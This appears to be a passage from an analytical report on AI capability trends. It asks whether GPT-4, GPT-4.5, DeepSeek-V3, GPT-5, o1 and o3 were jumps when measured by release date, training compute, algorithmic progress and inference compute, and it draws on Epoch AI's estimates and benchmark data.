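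C is training compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute was used. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's run began, without using any partial results, and the forecast closely matched the final loss.

A loss figure means little to anyone deciding whether a model is useful or dangerous. OpenAI therefore made a second forecast, for HumanEval, a benchmark in which the model has to write short Python functions. Here it extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch's estimate is right, that means about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifteenth of what GPT-3 took. The relationship OpenAI used was

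−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants and the average runs over a set of problems. The left side is large when a model rarely solves the problems and falls towards zero as it approaches solving them every time.

A smooth curve of this kind can look abrupt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thousandfold increase in compute cuts the left side from 2 to 0.5. With natural logarithms, the typical pass rate (the geometric mean) then rises from e^(−2), or 14%, to e^(−0.5), or 61%. Models go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding while staying on the same curve. Another thousandfold increase cuts the left side by the same factor, to 0.125, but raises the pass rate only to 88%.

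OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its HumanEval forecast, because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to measure the rate. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and published the chart for one, the third easiest. It reports that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The exclusion matters more than that miss, because a new ability would appear on the problems that small models cannot solve at all, and the method cannot forecast performance on those.

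OpenAI also reported results on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model reads about a bet and judges whether taking it was a good decision given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A line fitted to the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

David Owen of Epoch AI ran a broader test of the same idea a year later, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He took published scores from eleven model families, whose compute spanned five orders of magnitude, and checked how well the smaller models' scores predicted those of the larger ones. Extrapolating over one order of magnitude of compute gave an average error of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks.

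GPT-4 used roughly one order of magnitude more training compute than PaLM. Going by Owen's figures, an outsider who knew GPT-4's compute could have predicted its average performance fairly well, but would often have been badly wrong about a particular skill. The models in the study are old, and few had any training for long reasoning, so the error figures may not apply to later models.

### Does lying on the compute curve rule out a jump?

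GPT-4's performance matched the prediction from its compute, which is a reason to think it was not a discontinuity. One objection is that only OpenAI could see the curve. It published its charts after the model was finished, and it scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, which hides the real amount. A government or a rival laboratory in 2022 had no such chart and would have had to judge the jump by calendar time.

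Outsiders could still predict part of the jump. *GPT-4 Predictions*, an essay posted a month before the release, started from a guess about compute and used published scaling research to estimate the best model size and amount of data, then the loss, and then benchmark scores. It forecast 79.4% on MMLU, where the record was 75.2%, and GPT-4 reached 86.4%. The essay was right that GPT-4 would set a new record, but it predicted less than half of the improvement. It also assumed 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of Epoch's later estimate. Outsiders could use the public scaling curve, but they didn't know OpenAI's compute budget, and that alone may account for much of the error. The objection therefore still holds for the question of how much warning the outside world had.

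A second objection is that predicting a model's loss is not the same as predicting its capabilities. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes one way that loss can improve while a test score gets worse. On a multiple-choice question, a model scores a point only if it gives the right answer a higher probability than each wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer 10% and the most likely wrong answer 8%, with the rest spread over text that isn't an answer. A larger model gives them 30% and 35%. Its loss on the right answer is much lower, but its score has fallen from one to zero. Forecasting the score therefore also requires knowing how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale, which can't be worked out from the loss on the right answer.

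The HumanEval forecast partly answers this, because a pass rate measures a capability. It also helps that errors on single questions and tasks tend to cancel in an average. Epoch AI even uses scores on many benchmarks to estimate the training compute of models for which it is undisclosed. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is crude, but the error is small compared with GPT-4's eightfold increase in training compute over PaLM. This reply works for general capability, but it does little to address concerns about one specific dangerous skill, for which Owen's 18-point error is the relevant one.

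Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also raise scores with little compute. Google's Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on instructions with 0.2% more compute, set the MMLU record of 75.2% that GPT-4 broke. U-PaLM, another light retraining of the same model, scored 70.7%. Part of the difference came from having Flan-PaLM write out its reasoning and taking the most common answer from several attempts. If OpenAI's post-training improved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some of the gain would be a shift of the curve rather than movement along it.

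Post-training can't explain GPT-4's high scores on the academic benchmarks, because OpenAI ran them on the base model, before any training from human feedback. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model and the finished one did equally well on average. Post-training may have mattered more for qualities that exams don't measure. Human raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts, but that comparison mixes the effects of scale and post-training. The training data also changed. OpenAI included part of the practice set for GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's training text, so the rise from GPT-3.5's 57% to GPT-4's 92% on that test isn't purely a result of scale.

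The most serious gap in the inference is that OpenAI's forecast cannot show whether GPT-4's methods were better than those behind GPT-3.5 or PaLM. Every small model in the forecast used GPT-4's own methods, so the forecast shows only that those methods scaled smoothly. An improvement that OpenAI had already made would have improved the small models and GPT-4 together.

Scaling within one model family has added 9 to 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, so an eightfold increase should add roughly 8 to 14. GPT-4 scores 13 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, so compute alone could explain the gap if the GPT-3.5 Turbo of June 2023 took as much compute as the GPT-3.5 of 2022. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it did.

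Models with better-documented compute are a safer comparison. Claude 3 Opus is unsuitable because Epoch inferred its compute from its benchmark scores. But the developers of Falcon-180B, an open model from Abu Dhabi, reported its compute, which comes to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 used between five and six times as much, which should add 7 to 11 points, but it scored 14 points higher. Falcon-180B also came out six months after GPT-4.

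Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released sixteen months after GPT-4, supports a similar conclusion. Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.8 times Epoch's figure for GPT-4. It scores 129.0, less than 3 points more than GPT-4, which is about the gain expected from the extra compute alone. If Meta's methods had been sixteen months of ordinary algorithmic progress ahead of those OpenAI used for GPT-4, the gain should have been several points larger.

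The intervals on these scores are several points wide, and GPT-4 may have used more compute than Epoch estimates. But even at the top of Epoch's range, Llama 3.1-405B would be only 3 or 4 points above GPT-4's curve. Both comparisons suggest that OpenAI's methods in 2022 were ahead of the methods other developers used a year or more later. If so, GPT-4 reflected both a large training run and a shift of the curve, and OpenAI's forecast could not show the shift because every model on its chart had already benefited from it.

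## GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5: steady progress by date, uneven use of compute

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the best models improved at a fairly steady rate by release date, apart from a speed-up when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Their training compute changed much less regularly from model to model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, from China's DeepSeek, used about a sixth as much as GPT-4 and beat it. GPT-5 then beat both GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, probably with less compute than GPT-4.5.

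Epoch AI fits one calendar trend to the record-setting models without reasoning training and another to the reasoning models. The table compares the first three models with the non-reasoning trend and the last two with the reasoning trend. Its compute column combines Epoch's estimates with the rough calculations explained below.

| Model | ECI | Trend for its release date | Training compute relative to GPT-4 |
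|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | 134.4 | about 1/6 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 137.6 | 135.6 | 6 to 27 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 146.9 | 148.9 | roughly 11 to 23 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | probably less than GPT-4.5 |

All five are within about three points of their line.

### GPT-4.5 and its tenfold increase

Many people who followed AI closely found it hard to see what GPT-4.5's extra compute had achieved. In *GPT-4.5*, a review in the Interconnects newsletter, the writer nearly apologizes for having expected the effects of this round of scaling to be obvious. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

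GPT-4.5 scored 5 points below OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and only 1.8 points above the best earlier model without reasoning training, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash released three weeks before. It scored 11.4 points above GPT-4, which was released almost exactly two years earlier. This is a gain of 5.8 points a year, close to the trend of 6.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, the usual estimate of ten times GPT-4's compute rests partly on OpenAI's comment that each new order of magnitude of compute brings new capabilities. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch appears to have inferred this figure from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, so it can't be used to test whether those scores match the compute.

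The hardware gives a better estimate. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If OpenAI achieved 40% of that, the run used between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute. A tenfold increase would have been below the trend, since the usual growth of 4.5-fold a year comes to 19-fold over the same period.

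If a tenfold increase in compute added as much to GPT-4.5 as it does within Meta's Llama families, 9 to 15 ECI points, then two years of better methods and data contributed at most 2 points of its 11-point gain over GPT-4. Yet other developers' results show that methods had improved a great deal. DeepSeek-V3, released two months before GPT-4.5, scored 7 points more than GPT-4 with about a sixth of its compute. With GPT-4's methods, that cut in compute should have lowered the score by 7 to 12 points.

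Some of GPT-4.5's 11 points came from better methods, unless OpenAI missed nearly everything its competitors had found, so the extra compute added less than it would have in the Llama families. xAI's Grok 3 fits the same pattern. Epoch estimates that it used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 22 times GPT-4's compute, and it scored 139.1. At 9 points per factor of ten, the extra compute alone should have produced about all of its gain over GPT-4, which again leaves almost nothing for better methods.

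One possible explanation is that returns to compute diminish at this scale. Another is that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 too early for it to benefit from what the field learned in the months before its release. Epoch thinks the training probably took place between May and September 2024.

tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, reached a more positive verdict. Pretraining is the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The post fits benchmark performance against pretraining compute for eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as ten times GPT-4's compute would predict. However, Llama 3 sets a low bar. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose with compute only about 70% as fast in the Llama 3.1 family as on average across three Llama families. The post's calculation also gives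 compute the credit for everything else OpenAI changed between the two models.

### How fast methods improve

Dividing GPT-4.5's gain between compute and methods requires an independent estimate of algorithmic progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Epoch AI collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted statistical models relating their skill at predicting text to their size, training data and date. If a later model predicts text better than its size and data would suggest, the fit attributes the difference to better methods. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

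Epoch tried dozens of versions of the statistical model, and they gave a wide range of rates because compute and methods improved together over this period. The estimate also covers only progress in pretraining, not post-training.

Ho and colleagues based their 2025 estimate on benchmark scores. They used the Llama families to estimate how much capability rises with compute. For every other model, they subtracted the capability explained by compute and treated the remainder as the quality of the model's methods. Among the most capable models at each date, the remainder rose fast enough to cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year.

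The result depends heavily on the slope. Using the slope from the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold saving a year, and using the one from Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. If compute does little for capability, as it seems to in Llama 3.1, better methods have to explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues suspect that the Llama 3.1 figure is wrong but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Both calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarizes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that challenge this assumption. Gundlach's team retrained older model designs with and without certain innovations, then extrapolated the differences to frontier levels of compute. They account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends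 on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of 2.6 for improvements that help equally at any scale.

| Estimate | Yearly saving in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024), predicting text | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains independent of scale | 1.09-fold | none given |

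If OpenAI's methods became 2.8 times as efficient each year, they would have become nearly eight times as efficient between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Together with ten times the compute, that is a 77-fold increase in effective compute. Splitting the 11.4-point gain in proportion to the orders of magnitude each contributed attributes about 6 points to compute and 5 to methods. At sixfold a year, the split is between 4 and 5 points for compute and 7 for methods. These estimates depend on the assumption that OpenAI kept up with the field, but at either rate compute accounts for far less than the whole gain.

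### DeepSeek-V3 and the shock of January 2025

DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts, and only the active ones count towards compute. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives 37 billion active parameters and about 15 trillion tokens of pretraining for a version of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

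6 × (37 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

GPT-4 took 6.3 times as much, by Epoch's estimate, and V3 scored 6.9 points higher.

The public shock came a month later, when R1 triggered a trillion-dollar selloff of technology shares, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Neither DeepSeek model was a jump when judged by date. V3 was a point below the trend for models without reasoning training, and R1 was about three points below both the reasoning trend and o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. The models stood out for how little compute DeepSeek had apparently needed.

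Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that even this was no break, because V3's cost fit the existing trend of falling costs. If V3 had only matched GPT-4, its compute would fit the trend almost exactly. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and if the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls 6.4-fold in that time. DeepSeek used 6.3 times less compute for V3 than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

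But V3 was better than GPT-4, and the extra 7 points would normally take three to six times as much compute. Counting those points, DeepSeek's methods were 18 to 37 times as efficient as GPT-4's, which means efficiency improved 5- to 7.5-fold a year. This agrees with Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold a year, although their data may include V3. By the older estimate of 2.8-fold a year, V3 came one to almost two years early. Amodei's argument therefore holds if algorithmic progress was already as fast as the 2025 estimate implies.

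DeepSeek-V3 appears to have cost less to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI quotes Amodei as saying that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train" and that its training did not involve a larger or more expensive model. Training V3 would take about 2.3 million hours on H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed. At the rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI uses for OpenAI, that would cost $3.5 million to $7 million. If "a few" means three, DeepSeek's run was four to nine times cheaper.

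The two models were released six months apart, long enough for a 1.7-fold saving at the older rate or a 2.5-fold saving at the newer one. Counting from when Anthropic trained Sonnet might stretch the gap to a year, which would allow a three- to sixfold saving. V3 also scored 3 points above the original Sonnet, though 1 point below the version Anthropic released in October 2024. So most of the cost reduction fits the trend, but DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of it.

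V3 looks far more surprising beside Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which came out five months earlier. V3 scored 4 points higher with less than a tenth of the compute. But Meta's methods were not especially efficient, so this comparison exaggerates how far DeepSeek had advanced the frontier.

V3's compute figure may also omit some of the computation behind its score. Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of training on the output of other companies' models, in which case those companies did part of the computation. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 137.1, 4 points above the original and within a point of GPT-4.5. If the update used the same pretrained model, as seems likely, the gain came from post-training and took little additional compute.

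### GPT-5, measured from two predecessors

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *The New Yorker*, the *Financial Times* and *New Scientist* ran articles suggesting that AI progress was slowing. *Obsolete* argues that the critics were wrong to compare GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, when GPT-4 had been compared with much older technology. On the ECI, GPT-5 is 2.5 points above OpenAI's o3-pro, released two months earlier, and 24 points above GPT-4. It is almost exactly on the calendar trend for reasoning models.

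METR's time horizon supports this view. Epoch AI reports that it grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete describes similar figures as a relative slowdown, but the second interval was also shorter, and the horizon doubled about every six months in both.

The public reaction did not match progress measured by either date or compute. *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* points out that GPT-5, unlike R1, led the field when it came out. Yet many people in Washington took GPT-5 as a sign that capabilities would not improve much more.

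In *GPT-5*, Wildeford also considered the model's results roughly as expected, but warned that benchmarks tend to use well-specified tasks with answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is trained to repeat whatever scored well, works best on such tasks. The ECI may therefore overstate how much GPT-5 improved at messier work.

GPT-5's training compute was much further from the usual pattern. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much compute as the last, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the series. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

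Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until late 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning training then let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train now costs $20 million to pretrain and still $2 million to post-train.

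OpenAI could in principle have applied the same training to GPT-4.5, or to a smaller model for much longer. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, and that competition from companies such as Anthropic put pressure on it not to wait.

xAI's Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scored 3 points lower. Epoch puts its training cost at about $500 million. At $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour and 40% of maximum speed, that buys 2.4 × 10^26 to 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch has no comparable figure for GPT-5, but notes that most leading models since GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If GPT-5 did too, OpenAI beat Grok 4 with about a quarter of its compute or less. The ratio is a guess built on two uncertain numbers, though the direction is fairly safe.

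Whether GPT-5 was a jump against compute depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It scored 12.4 points above GPT-4.5 just over five months later. At 9 to 15 points per factor of ten, that would normally take 7 to 24 times as much compute, and GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor. Better methods usually save a factor of only 1.6 in that time at Epoch's 2024 rate, or 2.2 at Ho and colleagues' rate. **Compared with GPT-4.5, GPT-5 represents between one and three years of algorithmic progress in five months.**

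The comparison with GPT-4 looks much more ordinary. If GPT-5 used three times GPT-4's compute, the extra compute would account for 4 to 7 of the 24 points. The other 17 to 20 points would imply that OpenAI's methods became 13 to 150 times as efficient in 2.4 years, or a factor of 3 to 8 per year. Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate falls within that range, and the older 2.8-fold rate is just below it.

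The difference arises because GPT-4.5 gained so little from its extra compute that GPT-5 had to improve a lot to return to the trend. AI Impacts would not count a field's return to its old trend as a discontinuity, so by that standard GPT-5 was not one.

Gundlach and colleagues' result leads to a different answer. If most past savings depended on training at ever larger scale, a developer that stayed within three times GPT-4's compute should have gained little from them. Improvements of 9% a year would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 since GPT-4. At that rate, GPT-5's factor of at least 13 would be a large jump from either predecessor.

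However, their study ends in 2023, before the new reasoning training, which may account for most of the jump. If that training reduced the compute needed by a factor of ten, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, all other improvements since GPT-4 reduced it by a factor of 1.3 to 15, or 1.1 to 3.1 per year. That range is compatible with the older estimate for pretraining. GPT-5 then looks like ordinary progress in methods plus one unusually large improvement, which had already appeared in OpenAI's o1.

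### What the training-compute figures leave out

Epoch AI's compute estimates are rough even for the compute they include. Epoch labels an estimate "confident" if it is accurate to within a factor of three. If ECI rises 9 to 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a threefold error shifts a model's expected ECI by 4 to 7 points, compared with a gap of 4.5 points between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5.

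Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison further, because it began as a small part of total training compute. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, then raises reinforcement learning to 10. Total training compute grows by only 9%, so on a chart of capability against total compute, the new model appears almost directly above the old one, as if the developer had found a better method. Plotting capability against reinforcement-learning compute would instead show the improvement as movement along the curve, produced by a tenfold increase. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. That range is too wide for outsiders to tell how much of the gain over GPT-4.5 came from better methods and how much from more reinforcement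 learning.

Each further gain of this kind takes more compute than the last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Starting from 1% of a pretraining run, a 10,000-fold increase would take a hundred times the compute of the pretraining run. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, and concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than another year. After that, further gains would require large increases in total training compute.

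When a model is trained on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written, it is unclear whose compute to count. The same problem arises with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to write training material for GPT-5, adding the compute for both models would put GPT-5 above GPT-4.5 instead of below it. But a company can use one large model to teach many smaller ones, and adding its full compute to each of them would count the same computation several times. Ho and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress. They could do this only for models they knew to be distilled, and developers often don't disclose distillation.

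The largest omission from Epoch's training-compute figures is experiments. The figures cover the final run that produced a released model, but not the trial runs its developer used to work out how to train it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training that year, while the cluster sizes, durations and prices above imply that GPT-4.5's final run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

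Some of what looks like algorithmic progress on a chart of final training runs therefore comes from compute used outside those runs. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

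## o1 and o3: a break by date, a smooth curve in inference compute

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. It solved three in four problems on a hard school mathematics contest, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time and only four months old, solved about one in ten. In December OpenAI reported that o1's successor, o3, solved 76% of a set of visual puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had used little extra training compute for o1, so its results are a jump whether plotted by date or by training compute. OpenAI's charts show o1 improving smoothly as inference compute increases.

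### How o1 came to think for longer

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so a model that answers at once can apply little computation to a hard problem. If it first writes out its working, called a chain of thought, each step can use the results of earlier steps, and the total computation grows with the length of the working. Models before o1 could write a chain of thought when asked, but making it very long helped little because they tended to repeat themselves or build on an early mistake.

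OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to make better use of its chain of thought. It has published few details, but the open studies that followed share a basic method. In the experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a model attempts each mathematics problem 16 times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the attempts that scored above the average of the 16. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when it was stuck. When a model can do these things, a longer chain of thought is more likely to end in a correct answer.

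The extra training took relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts it at probably less than 20% of the underlying model's training compute. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, Khatri and colleagues give a firmer figure of 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute.

### The contest results and the two charts

OpenAI's headline test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Each exam has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

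| Model | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 attempts | Best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

Most of these figures come from OpenAI's appendix. The main text gives 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking setting, so even the single attempt used a lot of inference compute.

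OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on a single attempt. One plots it against the compute spent on reinforcement learning, the other against the compute o1 used to answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and on both charts the points lie close to a rising straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off these axes, but Ord worked out that each covers about two orders of magnitude, and a later version of the charts with relative numbers confirms it. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, which gives

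accuracy ≈ a + 30·log10(inference compute)

with accuracy in percentage points. This can hold only in the middle of the range, since accuracy can't pass 100%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase.

The missing absolute numbers matter more than the missing relative ones, because without them outsiders can't tell how much compute an 80% score took or where GPT-4o would sit on the same chart. If o1's line continued below its lowest point, it would reach GPT-4o's 10% at about half the compute of o1's shortest answers. The published charts don't show whether GPT-4o used about that much compute, which would put it on the extended curve, or much more, which would put it well below.

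### o3 and 172 times the compute

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, tried an early version of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two settings.

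| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens, all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

A 172-fold increase in compute is 2.24 tenfold increases, so the extra 11.8 points come to 5.3 points per tenfold increase. Each extra puzzle solved cost about $38,000, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. We also can't tell from two settings whether the curve between them is straight.

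This is much shallower than o1's 30 points per tenfold increase, partly because a model that already solves three quarters of the puzzles has little room to improve. Comparing failures is fairer. On AIME, thinking for longer halved o1's failures with each tenfold increase in compute. The additional attempts at ARC-AGI cut o3's failures by only about a quarter per tenfold increase, and majority voting cut o1's AIME failures by about a fifth. The tests differ, but a single long chain of thought seems to use compute better than many separate attempts.

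The dollar figures are less stable than the compute ratio because they depend on a price list. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, put the cost of o3's low-compute run on 400 public puzzles at $6,677. ARC Prize later repriced the same run at $66,772.

Language models' ARC-AGI scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, or 1.25 points a year. By AI Impacts' method, o3's 75.7% was 56 years ahead of that trend. But the scores follow an S-shaped curve, so a straight line is a poor guide. On the curve that Epoch AI fits to ARC-AGI, going from 5% to 76% takes about 20 points on the ECI. Models without reasoning training gained 6 ECI points a year, and at that rate o3 was a little under three years ahead.

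Even this probably overstates the lead. OpenAI had trained the early o3 on three quarters of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training. In April 2025 OpenAI released a different model, with less inference compute available. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. Language models also competed with specialized programs, and by December 2024 a large ensemble of these low-compute programs could score 81% on another private set of the puzzles.

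### Could GPT-4o have got there with more compute?

In ARC Prize's view, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." OpenAI's smooth charts can't show whether the step from GPT-4o to o1 was smooth, because every point on them is o1. That depends on how well GPT-4o would have done with the same inference compute, and the AIME results allow a rough test.

With 64 attempts and a majority vote, GPT-4o rose from 9.3% to 13.4%, a gain of 2.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. One attempt by o1 scored 74.4%. Epoch AI's token counts for Anthropic's models suggest that these two results used fairly similar amounts of inference compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking generated roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If o1 generated about 60 times as many as GPT-4o, its single attempt used about as much compute as GPT-4o's 64.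 o1 may have used more at its maximum setting, but at 2.3 points per tenfold increase, GPT-4o would have needed another 27 orders of magnitude of compute to reach o1's score.

It would have stalled long before that. Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. When a model usually makes the same mistake, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that majority voting and scoring models both level off after several hundred attempts.

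The older models do much better when something can check their answers. Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, and found that it often rose in line with the logarithm of the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude. In software, a program's tests can pick out the attempt that works. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score of any system at the time was 43%. The gain was 17 points per tenfold increase in attempts, and it came from an ordinary model two months before OpenAI announced o1.

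So a fairly steep and smooth curve in inference compute already existed for tasks with a reliable checker. OpenAI saw the same effect with a version of o1 trained further for programming. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, 50 randomly chosen submissions per problem would have scored 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

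This suggests a more modest reading of the whole step, in which reinforcement learning only makes a model do on its first attempt what it could already do on its thousandth. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested two open models with 12 and 14 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The most common result was a higher score on one attempt and a lower score on the best of 1,024 attempts. The trained models were more reliable, but they no longer solved some problems that the originals occasionally solved.

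One exception was BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely got right, where training raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage at 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also compared one model's strategies before and after training. After training, it used fewer strategies per question (2.7 on average, down from 3.2), but 13% of its answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to prove that the original model could never have found those strategies.

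High coverage on AIME can reflect luck as well as ability. Someone guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time.

GPT-4o's coverage would have been of little use to a user without an answer key. The deflationary reading may be right about where o1's solutions came from, but the jump in correct final answers is just as large.

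### How much of the step was a shift

Measured against training compute, nearly all of o1's gain over GPT-4o was above trend. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4 on the ECI, and o1 scores 142.7. A 20% increase in training compute should add about one point. The full 13-point gap would normally take 8 to 30 times as much training compute, or one to three years of algorithmic progress at 2.8-fold or sixfold a year. Epoch AI reached its rough figure of tenfold by a different method. For each of three benchmarks, it fitted a curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much.

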